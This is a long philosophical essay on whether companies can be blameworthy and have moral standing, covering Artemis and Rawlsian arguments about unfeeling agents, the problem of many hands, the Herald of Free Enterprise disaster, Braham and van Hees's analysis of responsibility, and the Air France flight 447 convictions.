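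Even if Silver is right, the law might not change much. We value our privacy and our lives, but companies seem to value mainly the security of their assets and the ability to pay their shareholders, which the law already protects. Silver also stresses that corporate rights would not allow companies to override ours, and doubts that accepting such rights would require a radical change in the law.

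### Artemis

Silver's Kantian argument suggests that we might owe something to a company even if nothing is good or bad for it. Mogensen defends the general idea with an imaginary agent called Artemis, who could be an alien or a robot. She reflects on what to do and acts on her conclusions. Her value judgements are reasonably accurate and consistent, she understands the world well enough to choose sensibly, and nobody has manipulated her into her values. Mogensen thinks this makes her autonomous. But she never feels joy, sorrow, pleasure or pain, so on Mogensen's account of welfare nothing can benefit or harm her, and the question is whether we can still wrong her.

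The answer relies on Warren Quinn's distinction between the *morality of humanity* and the *morality of respect*. The first is about being humane, and asks us to promote the welfare of people and animals. The second limits what we may do to rational agents because they have the authority to run their own lives, even badly. Mogensen argues that Artemis is protected only by the morality of respect, whereas many animals are protected only by the morality of humanity.

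One argument for moral standing without welfare starts from the respect we owe other people's choices. Suppose your housemate is a vegan and you secretly add meat to her lentil stew, in amounts too small to taste. This is wrong whether she avoids meat for her health or on principle, and whether you are worried about her or think she needs more protein to look after her sick mother. Respect for her choices therefore doesn't depend on whether the choices, or your reasons for interfering with them, concern her own welfare. If so, it is hard to see why we could ignore the choices of someone who has no welfare.

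The other argument is about killing. David Chalmers imagines *Vulcans*, who are conscious and have intellectual and moral goals but feel no emotion, pleasure or pain. If only welfare mattered, it would be acceptable to kill any number of them to give a hamster a tasty berry. Chalmers thinks such killing would be monstrous, and Mogensen is inclined to agree. Autonomy would explain why, and also why killing a person seems about equally wrong whether they are young or old, happy or depressed, even though some people lose far more welfare by dying than others.

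Vulcans are conscious, but Mogensen doubts that consciousness alone is enough to explain why we shouldn't kill them. A creature fixed to the seabed whose entire mental life is a single low, muffled sound would be conscious, but it wouldn't seem to matter much more than an unconscious organism growing next to it. Vulcans must have something else that matters, and autonomy is an obvious candidate.

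Consciousness may still be necessary, which would exclude companies. Mogensen tentatively considers two possible reasons. The first is that autonomy earns respect only in a conscious being. This looks like a prejudice, because the same interference would matter when done to a conscious agent but not to an unconscious one. The second is that nothing can be autonomous without being conscious. Some people with damage to the brain's visual areas have *blindsight*. They report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet can often guess correctly whether an object is there. They don't seem justified in believing that it is there, perhaps because nothing appears to them. If justified beliefs about the world depend on conscious perception, an unconscious agent can't have the understanding that autonomy requires.

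This second argument is weaker against companies than against machines. A company learns about the world from its employees, who can see, and people can be justified in believing what others have seen and reported. A critic may reply that somebody has to understand the reports, and that only the employees do. The same disagreement arises over whether the employees' moral understanding can count as the company's.

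If companies don't have to be conscious to be autonomous, some may be rather like Artemis. They review their plans, judge what is worth doing and act on the result. Mogensen's concern is with values that an agent can't shed and had no control over acquiring. This could be a problem for companies, since their founders usually decide what they are for, but a firm that can rewrite its own constitution may have no such values. Mogensen also offers these conditions as sufficient for autonomy, not necessary, so a firm that failed one might still be autonomous.

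Anyone who accepts all this has to accept some of what the old argument called absurd. We would need a good reason to break up an autonomous company, and its lack of feeling wouldn't be one. But the conclusion that blame can be fitting without welfare would still hold. Artemis has no welfare, but she can judge what is right and control what she does, so she seems to meet List and Pettit's conditions for blame. We would also owe her respect, so she would be an example of blame without welfare but with moral standing.

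Respect would also entitle a company to less than concern for its welfare would. Mogensen observes that people have a claim on our help if they need money for food or medicine, but not if they want it for their church, even if the church matters more to them than eating. Our duties to help others depend especially on their welfare. So although we might have to leave an autonomous company alone, we would have no duty to rescue it from bankruptcy for its own sake.

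### Citizens who feel nothing

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar use John Rawls's political philosophy to reach a similar conclusion about future AI systems. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls looked for an account of who counts as a full and equal member of society that people of different faiths and philosophies could accept. His answer was anyone with two *moral powers*: a sense of justice, and the ability to form and pursue a conception of the good. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience, so an AI system with no feelings could in principle be a person in Rawls's sense, though they don't think any present system is.

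Someone with a sense of justice understands fair terms of cooperation and acts because of them, not merely in line with them. Rawls worried about people who keep to fair terms only as long as it suits them, because a society of such people would become unstable when the balance of power changed. The important question is therefore whether someone would keep to the terms even when they would gain by breaking them, rather than whether they feel committed to them. An agent without feelings could reliably keep to the terms in such cases.

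A conception of the good is a view of what makes life worthwhile. It need not mention feelings, since an artist might live entirely for her work and not care whether she is happy. And Rawls did not think that people have stronger claims on society because they want something more intensely.

Both powers matter because members of a free society have to justify some of their actions to one another. You need a sense of justice to offer others a justification they could accept. If you had no conception of the good, you would have no ends that others could help or hinder, so they would have nothing of this kind to justify to you.

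Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue against adding a requirement of sentience by imagining a society in which unfeeling agents work alongside humans and scrupulously follow the rules. When everyone's output is shared out, the humans tell these agents that they get nothing because they have no feelings: "you may put in but you cannot take out." It is hard to see how anyone could justify this to agents who can discuss whether it is fair. In another example, an upgrade gives one of these agents about as much experience as a shrimp has. It would be strange if that took the agent from the moral status of a chair to full citizenship.

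Someone could object that shrimps are a convenient choice, because a bigger change in experience would make a bigger difference. But this requires a threshold, and an agent with both powers that fell just below it might be capable of real joy and suffering and still have no say in the laws that governed it.

Neither example transfers easily to companies. Many firms would lack what Rawls calls a sense of justice, because they would stop complying with fair terms if it became profitable to do so. Even a fair-minded company differs from the agents who contribute but can't take anything out, because what it earns goes largely to its employees, lenders and shareholders. The citizens among them already have votes, and if the company had one as well, some of these people would decide how to cast it. That is a reason to deny companies the vote even if they have both moral powers, and it doesn't depend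 on whether companies can feel. It doesn't apply to a machine that has no members.

### What we seem to owe to companies

Lovett and Riedener want to explain why we seem to owe it to organisations to keep our promises to them and be grateful to them, but not to give them votes. They consider and reject two simple explanations.

The first explanation, that we owe duties of promise-keeping, gratitude and repair to an organization's individual members, faces three objections. A promise to Oxford University seems to outlast the people who accepted it. We may owe an orphanage gratitude even if its staff only did their jobs, which doesn't usually earn gratitude. And you can't make up for letting the university down by giving its professors personal gifts.

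The second explanation is that we owe these things to the organisation because of some feature it has. If the feature is rational agency, organisations should also have a vote and a right to life, since without these they would lose some or all of their agency. If the feature is welfare, organisations have all the claims that people have if they have welfare, and none if they don't. Lovett and Riedener see no principled reason to hold that agency supports claims to gratitude and kept promises while only welfare supports political rights and the right to life. They argue that killing someone interferes with their agency at least as much as breaking a promise to them does.

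Their own explanation is that people have an interest in taking part in successful group action. Running a good restaurant with your friends, for example, is valuable to you in a way that neither the cooking nor your friends' company is by itself. If you break your promise to Oxford, you make it harder for the university to act successfully, which sets back the interests of its present members. The best way to make amends is therefore to help the university. Votes for companies are different because everyone else has a strong interest in not letting companies distort policy. John D. Rockefeller had an interest in keeping Standard Oil together, but the interests of his competitors and customers outweighed it.

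This explains the pattern well, but it relies on two disputed claims. The first is that group action is especially valuable because it is so complex and sophisticated, which *Zombies Incorporated* questions because "less is often more". The second is that we owe something to someone only if it affects their welfare, which would mean we could owe nothing to Artemis. If Mogensen is right about her, Lovett and Riedener need another reason to deny that companies have claims of their own. They sketch an alternative, on which breaking a promise to an organisation infringes its members' autonomy, but this leaves open whether the organisation has any autonomy to infringe.

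Collins separates the question of whether a group's right is just a collection of its members' rights from the question of what justifies it. A company's right to buy property may not be reducible to anyone else's rights, but its only justification may be that it serves human interests. Collins calls a right *fundamental* if its justification doesn't depend on anyone else's rights or interests. Collins thinks that groups have a few fundamental rights, and that these depend on what human beings think and do.

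Collins bases both these rights and blameworthiness on something akin to sentience that groups get from their members. If Collins is right, the features that make a company a fitting target for blame also make it a moral patient. Blame and moral standing then aren't independent, and a company isn't an example of something blameworthy that lacks both welfare and moral standing.

*Zombies Incorporated* objects that if a company felt shame or fear through its members, those feelings should matter as much as any other human feelings, yet nobody worries about humiliating a company. Collins could reply that we do worry about humiliating the people who work there, and that we should not count their shame again as the company's. But that makes it harder to say what the company's own moral claim adds to theirs.

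*Zombies Incorporated* proposes that companies are at most *notable*, a lower kind of moral status, because they have no experiences. We should take account of something notable, but we may let our own interests decide how. For example, we could destroy a dangerous artefact and commemorate it in a museum, or let a firm go bankrupt because its toothpaste tastes terrible. Perhaps IKEA is notable in the way that a pyramid is. If something is instead *respectable*, its status limits what we may do to it, whatever our interests are.

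It is hard to tell how this differs from having no moral status. If our interests alone determine how we should treat a notable company, the company can never give us a reason to do something we don't already have an interest in doing. *Zombies Incorporated* accepts that if all moral status involves respect, companies probably have none. The two answers are nearly the same on what we owe companies for their own sake.

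### What we owe to those we blame

Blaming a company may create obligations towards it. If you ask a bank to justify its decision, you have to be willing to listen to the answer, because otherwise you aren't really asking. Blame is also fitting only if the company has no excuse, and the company is often the one that knows whether it has one. So it seems wrong to condemn a company without giving it some kind of hearing.

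We can have good reasons to hear a company out before blaming it without owing the company a hearing. A doctor should look at the scan before she blames a tumour for her patient's headaches, but she doesn't owe this to the tumour. Condemning a company too quickly may harm its staff and investors and let the real culprit escape. These are good reasons to hear the company out whether or not it has moral standing.

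Someone who follows Howells-Whitaker and Lazar might object that if we expect a company to justify itself to us, it seems unfair to refuse it any justification when we use the power of the state against it. They think that respecting others means accepting an obligation to justify our actions to them. But their argument applies only to agents with both moral powers, so it wouldn't protect a company that obeys the law only when doing so is profitable. That company might still be open to some kinds of blame, in which case we could demand reasons from it without owing it any.

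Björnsson and Hess's story about the polluted river raises the same problem from the company's side. Acme's equivalent of indignation at B-Corp's false accusation includes the belief that B-Corp showed ill will or a lack of regard for someone. If that someone is Acme, its indignation is fitting only if B-Corp owed Acme some regard. But Björnsson and Hess deny that being a moral agent makes a company a moral patient. They could say that B-Corp showed too little regard for Acme's employees and the public it misled, and that Acme is indignant on their behalf. This is consistent, although a company in Acme's position would normally complain that someone had lied about *it*.

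We can test whether a false accusation can wrong a company by imagining a case where no one else could be hurt. Suppose Purdue no longer exists, and someone invents another crime and blames it entirely on the company's procedures, explicitly clearing everyone who ever worked there. The lie is wrong because it deceives people, but it is hard to believe that it also wrongs Purdue. If someone told a similar lie about a dead woman with no surviving friends or relatives, many people would feel it wronged her. This suggests that we owe companies a hearing for the sake of other people and the truth. Silver could reply that we are simply less used to taking the company's side.

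### From patiency to agency

Most of these arguments are about whether agents must also be patients. Dorna Behdadi argues in the other direction, that we have reason to ascribe some agency to something if it is a moral patient.

Children are the easiest case. *Zombies Incorporated* describes blaming a child for eating a sweet she couldn't resist as a bluff, made in the hope that her behaviour will improve. But if we owe it to the child to help her become responsible, we may also owe it to her to start treating her as someone who can answer for what she does. Her moral standing would then be part of the reason for including her in the practice of blame.

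This kind of reason doesn't apply to a company that is owed nothing for its own sake. We might treat it as responsible because that is useful, or because it really has judgement and control, but not for its benefit. The argument also doesn't show that only patients can be agents, since something can have agency even if we lack this extra reason to ascribe it.

A reason to treat a child as an agent is also different from evidence that she is one. If she couldn't resist the sweet, blaming her isn't fitting, even if it does her good. The argument is more convincing when we are unsure what someone can do, as with an older child who may not have understood that she was being cruel. If we wrongly assume that she didn't understand, we fail to take her seriously, and we can owe her an apology for that.

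## The problem of many hands

The arguments so far are about whether blame fits companies, given what companies are like, but another argument starts from the damage they do. When an organisation does something terrible, the blame its members deserve can seem far too small for what happened, and some philosophers conclude that the organisation itself must deserve blame as well.

Many officials contribute in many ways to a government's decisions, so it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the results. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the *problem of many hands* in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He thought the usual responses, which assign responsibility according to the organisation's hierarchy or to the group as a whole, distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each official helped to cause the result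 and whether they acted of their own will.

The philosophers Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart defined the problem more narrowly in a 2015 book, discussed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*. They say it occurs when we can reasonably hold a collective, but no individual, morally responsible for an outcome.

Under Thompson's definition, somebody may be responsible even though we can't tell who. The 2015 definition includes the collective's responsibility, so using it to argue for corporate blame would assume the conclusion. It is safer to start with a *responsibility gap*, which is a wrong that seems to call for more blame than individuals deserve for it. This leaves open whether the wrong really does call for more blame.

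### Three problems with one name

People say that "nobody is to blame" for a disaster in at least three situations, and only one of them is a responsibility gap.

Sometimes a person is at fault but nobody can find out who. Suppose a hospital pharmacy sends out the wrong drug, and the records don't show which of five pharmacists filled the order. One of the five deserves the blame even if we never learn which one. The hospital may also deserve blame for a separate fault, keeping poor records.

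Sometimes we know who was at fault but cannot make them answer for it. They may have died or moved abroad, or prosecutors may lack the evidence to convict them. Purdue may be such a case, since prosecutors charged only the company, though the people who ran it may still deserve a great deal of blame.

A responsibility gap exists only when no individual was sufficiently at fault. Even if we knew exactly what each person did and could bring them all to court, we might find only minor failings behind a terrible result.

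Van de Poel and colleagues distinguish five senses of responsibility: a virtue, a duty to bring something about, having to give an account of oneself, deserving blame, and owing compensation. They describe a problem of many hands for each. A company may therefore compensate its victims in full and still leave them with no one who deserves blame.

### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On 6 March 1987 the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open, carrying 459 passengers and 80 crew. According to The Maritime Executive's *Remembering the Herald of Free Enterprise*, the sea flooded the decks immediately, and the ship had no watertight compartments. Within minutes the ferry was lying on its side in shallow water. The British government's page, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015), gives the number of deaths as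 193.

Mark Stanley, the assistant bosun, should have closed the doors, but he was asleep in his cabin. The first officer, Leslie Sabel, reported nothing to the captain, David Lewry, and Lewry sailed without checking. According to UK P&I Club's *The Capsizing of the Herald of Free Enterprise*, Lewry explained that he had used the same system as every previous captain of the ferry, that the company's senior captain had approved it, and that the company's standing orders didn't mention the doors.

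The company's ferries had left port with their bow or stern doors open at least five times before. Management heard about some of these incidents, but the captains of the other ferries did not. In 1985 one captain asked for lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, and managers on shore treated the request as a joke.

Mr Justice Sheen led a public inquiry. The Los Angeles Times article *Judge Blames 'Sloppiness' in Ferry Wreck* reported that he singled out Lewry, Sabel and Stanley for blame but also accused the owners, Townsend Thoresen, of "staggering complacency". He said the company was "riddled with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom.

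In 1990 the company, by then called P&O European Ferries (Dover), went on trial for manslaughter along with seven individuals. The judge accepted that a company could commit manslaughter. But under English law at the time, a company was guilty only if someone senior enough to count as its "directing mind" was personally guilty, and prosecutors could not combine several people's lesser faults into one serious fault. The judge directed the jury to acquit the company and five of the individuals, and the prosecution dropped its case against the other two. Parliament changed the law in 2007, so courts can now consider how a company's senior managers organised its activities.

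The failed prosecution over the Herald is weak evidence of a responsibility gap, though philosophers often use the case as an example of one. A criminal conviction requires proof of a very serious fault, so an acquitted director may still deserve a good deal of moral blame. Sheen's report found fault with everyone in the management, from the board down, but the trial shows most clearly that nobody could be made to answer.

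The difference between what the crew did and what followed is better evidence. Kent Online's *Zeebrugge ferry disaster* reports that the disaster haunted Stanley, who died at 58, and was said to have badly affected his health, work and family. Unlike the company, he was a fitting target for every kind of blame. But if he had been asleep on a ship with warning lights, it would probably only have left late. Much of the danger came from other people, most of whom had also done nothing that would normally be fatal.

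### Ten small risks

An example shows how a gap could arise. Suppose ten employees at a chemical plant each take a shortcut to save money. Each shortcut adds an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious leak this year. A risk of 1 per cent is tolerable, but the plant should not expose its neighbours to a total risk above 2 per cent.

Each shortcut has a 0.99 chance of not causing a leak, so the chance that none of the ten does is 0.99^10, or about 0.904. The chance of a leak is therefore about 9.6 per cent. Every employee has taken a risk that would have been acceptable alone, but the company is running nearly five times the risk it should.

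The example depends on the limit on total risk. If each shortcut brought enough benefit to justify its own risk, and nothing else mattered, ten shortcuts would bring ten times the benefit for slightly less than ten times the risk. The company would then have nothing to apologise for. The neighbours are wronged only if they have a claim not to face more than a certain risk, however much the plant saves.

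What the employees know also matters. If they all know about one another's shortcuts, each of them has a reason to stop or to speak up, and each is at fault for doing neither. If a safety manager is supposed to add up the risks and neglects to, most of the blame belongs to the manager. A real gap exists only if the employees are reasonably ignorant of what the others are doing and nobody has neglected a duty to find out.

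A company may know more than any of these people. If all ten employees recorded their shortcuts in its files, it had the information to work out the total risk. By De Haan's test, the company can take account of the danger only if this information can reach someone with the authority to act. If the information can reach such a person, but the company has no procedure for adding up its risks, the company seems to be at fault in a way that no employee is.

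Any of the ten shortcuts at the chemical plant could cause a leak by itself, whereas the Herald sailed with open doors only because several people failed at once. If three people each independently forgot a safety check once in a hundred sailings, all three would forget on the same sailing only once in a million. Five earlier sailings with open doors suggest that the company's checks were not independent. Each person was relying on the others, and only a change in how the company worked could have fixed that.

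### Pettit's argument from the shortfall

Strudler objects that once we have blamed Volkswagen's management, blaming Volkswagen adds nothing. Pettit answers this kind of objection in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007). The members of a company may have excuses that the company lacks, so the company may be fully fit for blame when they are not. An employee at the chemical plant can say that she didn't know about the other nine shortcuts. The company lacks that excuse if all ten were in its files. Blaming the company then makes up for the shortfall in responsibility that her excuse leaves.

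Pettit also worries that if we blamed only individuals, people could organise themselves so that their group did harm for their benefit while each of them had an excuse. This is a good reason to want companies to be open to blame. But it shows only that blaming them would be useful, and usefulness can't make blame fitting if a company lacks judgement or control.

Pettit would still blame the members for any part they played without an excuse. A company can act only through people, and under List and Pettit's account of control, those people still control what they do. Blaming both the company and its members prevents either from escaping responsibility by pointing to the other.

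On List and Pettit's account, a company's decision makes it almost certain that somebody will carry it out. Each employee can then excuse herself by saying that if she had refused to write the false report, a colleague would have written it. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, explains why this excuse fails. It assumes that the colleague would have been responsible instead, but the colleague could use the same excuse, and so could the next one. If it worked for anyone, nobody would be responsible for anything that several people were willing to do.

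### When individual blame leaves no gap

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argue that philosophers have been too quick to claim that there are responsibility gaps. They say that a person is morally responsible for an outcome if the person chose autonomously, the choice was a causal factor in the outcome, and the person had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. They use game theory to make the last two conditions precise.

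For causation, they use the *NESS test* ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). An act causes an outcome if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the outcome but would not have been enough without that act. At the chemical plant, two shortcuts create a risk of 1.99 per cent, just under the limit, and three create a risk of 2.97 per cent. So any three shortcuts are enough to break the limit, and each is necessary to its set of three. By this test, all ten employees caused the company to break the limit, although the company would still have broken it if any one of them had been more careful.

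Braham and van Hees compare the *avoidance potential* of a person's options to decide whether the person could have done otherwise. An option's avoidance potential is the probability that choosing it will not be a cause of the outcome, given what others can be expected to do. An alternative is *eligible* if we can reasonably demand that the person take it. A driver who hands his car to an armed robber is not responsible for the bank robbery that follows, because we can't reasonably demand that he risk his life by refusing.

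Suppose that person *i* chose the action *s* and that *A* is the outcome. If *s* was a causal factor for *A*, then *i* is responsible for *A* when there was an eligible alternative *s′* such that

ρᵢ(*s′*, *A*) > ρᵢ(*s*, *A*),

where ρᵢ is the avoidance potential of *i*'s action. In other words, *i* could reasonably have done something less likely to help bring about *A*.

This definition closes some apparent gaps in responsibility. When farmers ruin a shared pasture by grazing too many cows, no single farmer controls what happens to it. But if each farmer's cows were part of some set sufficient to ruin the pasture, and each could reasonably have kept fewer, all of them are responsible. In Pettit's example, three workers vote for a pay sacrifice that none of them supports, and each could have voted no on every question. If it is acceptable to vote against your own opinion to prevent a bad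 result, all three are responsible for the sacrifice. If it isn't, none of them is responsible. Braham and van Hees think we may be reluctant to ask experts to misreport their beliefs, so the answer depends on what the vote is for.

At the plant, who is responsible depends on what the employees could expect of one another. If they expected others to take shortcuts too, each could have lowered the chance of helping to break the limit by being more careful, so all ten are responsible. But if each had good reason to be certain that nobody else was taking a shortcut, a single shortcut would have had no chance of breaking the limit, and being more careful could not have lowered that chance. By the definition, nobody is then responsible for breaking it.

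Braham and van Hees call this kind of gap an *epistemic void*, because it comes from beliefs that are justified but false. They once argued that such voids are too rare to worry about, but in *Voids or Fragmentation* they admit that their argument was about committees and is not very convincing elsewhere. Unlike committee members, who sit in one room and vote on one question, a company's employees often have to trust people they have never met.

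The same paper proves that no way of making decisions together can avoid every problem. Braham and van Hees consider three properties:

- no one person can force any outcome they like
- every feature of every outcome has somebody who is responsible for it
- everyone who is responsible for some feature of an outcome is responsible for exactly the same features.

It can be proved that no decision procedure avoids dictatorship, gaps in responsibility and divided responsibility all at once. If we refuse to have a dictator and want to rule out gaps, we have to accept that different people will sometimes be responsible for different aspects of the same result.

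They give the example of a committee choosing among Ben, Alice and Charlie for a job in economics. Ben and Alice work on social choice theory, and Charlie is an econometrician. The vote is tied, and the chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for the department getting a social choice theorist, but not for its getting a man. The member who voted for Charlie is responsible for its getting a man, but not for its getting a social choice theorist. Only the chair is responsible for everything about the result.

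This suggests another explanation of why corporate disasters seem to have no culprit. Someone may be answerable for each part of the disaster, although nobody is answerable for the whole. Perhaps one manager failed to write an order about the doors, another refused to pay for lights, and a third kept quiet about the earlier incidents. If so, we could list every fault without finding one person whose guilt was proportionate to the disaster, and it isn't obvious that there should be such a person.

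Braham and van Hees reject responsibility gaps partly because gaps in cases like the Herald would let culpable managers escape blame. But if the managers are culpable, there is no gap. The danger is instead that people will wrongly believe there is one and stop looking for the managers. The theorem also concerns only individuals. Braham and van Hees accept that some gaps may disappear if groups can be responsible too, but they set that possibility aside.

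### The people who designed the system

A natural objection to blaming the company is that somebody designed the plant's procedures. If those procedures let ten people each take a dangerous shortcut without anyone adding up the risks, the designers should have seen the danger, and the blame that seems to be missing would belong to them.

Thompson thinks we should look for people who had the knowledge and power to correct a dangerous structure but failed to do so. They are responsible even for large-scale harm that results. An executive can be responsible without foreseeing the exact mistake, as long as they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, for example because the company rewarded people for finishing quickly.

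However, Thompson points out that the search for designers can lead back to the problem of many hands. An organisation's structure usually results from many decisions, and many failures to decide, over a long period. Some of the designers will have left. The people who noticed a defect may have had no power to fix it, while those with the power may not have known about it. At Townsend Thoresen, a captain could be left unable to see whether his ship's doors were shut simply because nobody had decided that he should be able to.

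Thompson therefore proposes that organisations appoint independent, knowledgeable overseers to monitor their structure and correct it or recommend corrections. If the overseers neglect this job, we can blame them for the next disaster. This could prevent future gaps in responsibility, but it doesn't tell us who is to blame for a disaster at a company that never appointed overseers. The company's failure to appoint them may itself be one for which no single person is answerable.

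Herman Veluwenkamp and Frank Hindriks, writing about artificial agents, call the idea of a responsibility gap incoherent and propose that we look instead for *control gaps*, in which an agent has less control over events than it ought to have. The idea also applies to the Herald, where Lewry was in charge of the ship's safety but couldn't see the doors from the bridge. Describing the problem this way shows what to fix without requiring anyone to decide how much blame a disaster calls for. But people who lost relatives on the ferry could understand what Lewry lacked and still want to know who deserves blame for it.

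### Does blaming the company protect its managers?

Blaming a company can be convenient for the people who run it, because the company can plead guilty and apologise while they keep their jobs. Thompson argues that if we hold only organisations responsible, we have to treat all their members as equally blameworthy or excuse them all, however much each one did.

Thompson's example is the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. It interviewed hundreds of people and wrote a 567-page report, but deliberately avoided blaming individuals. One of its chairmen later said a list of "bad actors" would have blown the commission apart. Critics, including families of the victims, complained that the commission held nobody accountable. Thompson thinks avoiding individual blame also made the report less useful, because one has to identify individual errors to separate them from structural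 defects.

Thompson says he objects to blaming only the organisation, and his objection is serious. It does not apply to Pettit's view, because Pettit blames members as well. People seem able to blame both, as Michael and Szigeti's participants did with a board and its members.

But even if a company and the people in it can both be blamed, prosecutors and journalists may not pursue both. They have limited time, and a company that admits guilt may be easier to deal with than a dozen executives who deny it. If blaming companies regularly drew attention away from individuals, we might have good reason to express that blame less often, or only after we had finished with the individuals, even though the company would still be blameworthy.

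### Would we lose anything by giving it up?

In *The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit*, John Hasnas grants for the sake of argument that companies are fit to bear moral responsibility, but argues that we should not hold them responsible. He thinks holding them responsible achieves nothing desirable that we couldn't achieve without it, and conflicts with the basic values of a liberal society.

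Thompson agrees with part of this. We can fine an organisation, make it pay compensation and condemn its behaviour without deciding whether it is a moral agent, and the fine will deter other organisations equally well either way. The long debate about corporate agency may therefore make little practical difference.

Condemnation is harder to separate from responsibility than Thompson suggests. We can call a flood terrible without thinking it responsible, but people who call a company callous mean that it failed to show others the regard it owed them. If companies aren't responsible for anything, that accusation is false, however well it deters others. So if we gave up the idea of corporate responsibility, we would have to stop saying much of what people now say about companies, or keep saying it without believing it.

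The objection also doesn't affect the case for blame without welfare, which is about whether blame is fitting, not whether we should express it. Hasnas grants for the sake of argument that companies meet Pettit's conditions, but objects to what we do next. Part of the worry about liberal values may be that innocent members suffer when we act against their company, but that depends on how we act and who bears the consequences.

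### Counting the same fault twice

If a company's failings consist of what its members did and failed to do, blaming both the members and the company may seem to count the same faults twice.

One reply is that there is no fixed amount of blame to divide among those responsible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* describes Michael Zimmerman's example of several people who push a boulder off a cliff onto a vehicle. If they had to divide a fixed amount of blame, each could reduce their share by inviting more friends to push. Zimmerman concludes that each can be fully responsible. Larry May thinks that a person's responsibility depends on how much they contributed, but he agrees that there is no fixed amount to distribute. So blaming a company need not reduce its members' blame or exceed a fixed total.

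This reply creates a problem for Pettit's argument. If there is no total amount of blame for a disaster, it is unclear what the blame individuals deserve could fall short of. Someone who says that the Herald disaster calls for more blame than the crew and managers deserve seems to be assuming such a total after all.

Pettit's argument doesn't require adding up wrongs, only comparing how serious they are. Running ferries for years with no reliable way to tell whether their doors are shut is a much graver wrong than sleeping through a shift. If no individual committed the grave wrong, blaming each person for their minor wrongs doesn't account for it, however many they committed.

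This also shows when blaming the company does count the same fault twice. Suppose one director at Townsend Thoresen had known everything about the doors, had full power to act and chose to do nothing. If we blamed the director for this decision, and then blamed the company merely because the director ran it, we would be describing one fault in two ways, and Strudler would be right that the second description added nothing. The company has a fault of its own only if its procedures or settled policies went wrong in a way that we can't attribute to one person's decision.

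### Harms that many companies share

Even if blaming a company makes up for a shortfall in blame among its employees, the same shortfall can arise among companies. Suppose ten companies each release a little waste into a river. Each amount would be harmless by itself, but the combined waste poisons the water. The companies have no common management, so they don't form a larger agent that could take the remaining blame.

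Giubilini and Levy argue in *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* that when a random collection of people fails to prevent a harm, only the individuals who failed to contribute are responsible. These people have no relationship that would create a further entity that could be responsible. The same is true of the ten companies if they have never dealt with one another.

We may still be able to blame each company for more than releasing a harmless amount of waste. In *Being implicated*, Björnsson imagines a man trapped under a beam after an earthquake. Three passers-by separately hear him calling for help, but none stops, because the site is dirty and the weather is bad. Any two of them could have saved him, but one alone could not. So no single passer-by's lack of concern explains his death. Björnsson thinks it can still be fitting to feel indignation towards all three over his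 death. Similarly, we might blame each company for the poisoned river if it ignored clear signs of what was happening.

Van de Poel and colleagues suggest a further duty for "occasional collections" of agents, who have no common aim but whom we can reasonably expect to organise themselves to prevent a harm. The companies might have had a duty to meet and agree on limits. Each could then be to blame for not trying, though a company that called a meeting would have an excuse if no others came.

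These replies may not cover every case. If each company was reasonably ignorant of the others, nobody is to blame for the poisoned river. Most people can accept this as a misfortune that calls for a regulator. A critic could ask why we don't accept the same thing when ten employees are reasonably ignorant of one another. The only good answer is that the employees belong to an organisation that can judge and control what it does, while the ten companies don't. Since the gap in blame looks the same in both cases, the argument for blaming the employer depends on its agency.

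### Flight 447

On 1 June 2009 Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Air France and the plane's manufacturer, Airbus, were the only defendants in the manslaughter trial. In 2023 a Paris court acquitted both. It found that they had been negligent, but that nobody had shown for certain that their negligence caused the crash.

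On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter over the 2009 crash of flight AF447. Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026) reported that the court called them "solely and entirely responsible" and ordered each to pay 225,000 euros, the maximum fine. According to Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*, the court described the crash as a "foretold catastrophe" that the companies could have prevented by acting sooner on known risks, including inadequate pilot training and ice in the pitot tubes, the plane's airspeed sensors.

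The conviction isn't final. Both companies said they would appeal, and Airbus (2026) said it would go to the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court. Airbus pointed out that the ruling contradicted the prosecutors' earlier submissions and the investigating judges' 2019 decision to dismiss the case. allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026) reported that a Paris court later gave the Spanish airline Swiftair the same maximum fine for manslaughter, on 28 September, over a 2014 crash in the Sahel.

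The flight 447 case avoids the obstacle that ended the Herald trial, since the court could convict the companies without trying any individual. But it doesn't show whether there was a responsibility gap. Nobody tried the managers who knew about the sensors or the training, so the court didn't have to decide how much blame any of them deserved. As a moral judgement about everyone involved, "solely and entirely responsible" would need much more support, because it would imply that no engineer or manager was even partly to blame. Thompson and Pettit would both want that shown for each person.

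After the verdict, Nelson Faria Marinho, who lost his son in the crash and leads a Brazilian victims' association, said that justice had yet to be served (Newsday, 2026).

### A missing culprit or a wish for one

The size of a disaster can't by itself show that somebody deserves blame for it. An earthquake can kill as many people as the Herald disaster did, and survivors may badly want a culprit even when nobody is to blame. When individuals turn out to deserve less blame than we expected, our expectation may have been wrong.

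We can test this by imagining a second ferry company. Its ships have indicator lights on the bridge and two independent checks on the doors, and it investigates every incident and warns all its captains about it. One night the lights fail, one officer has a stroke and another misreads a signal. The ship sails with its doors open, and 193 people die. Their families may feel the same need for a culprit as the families of those who died on the Herald. No individual deserves much blame, so the shortfall is at least as large. But it would be wrong to blame the company, because it did what it should have, given what it could have known.

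The problem of many hands therefore gives no independent support to the claim that companies can be blameworthy. A defender of corporate blame still has to show that a company can make judgements and control what it does, and that it did wrong without excuse. Otherwise, the shortfall in members' blame reflects only a wish for someone to blame. If the defender can show these things, blaming the company isn't redundant in a case of many hands, because the company may have committed a grave wrong when its members committed only minor ones.

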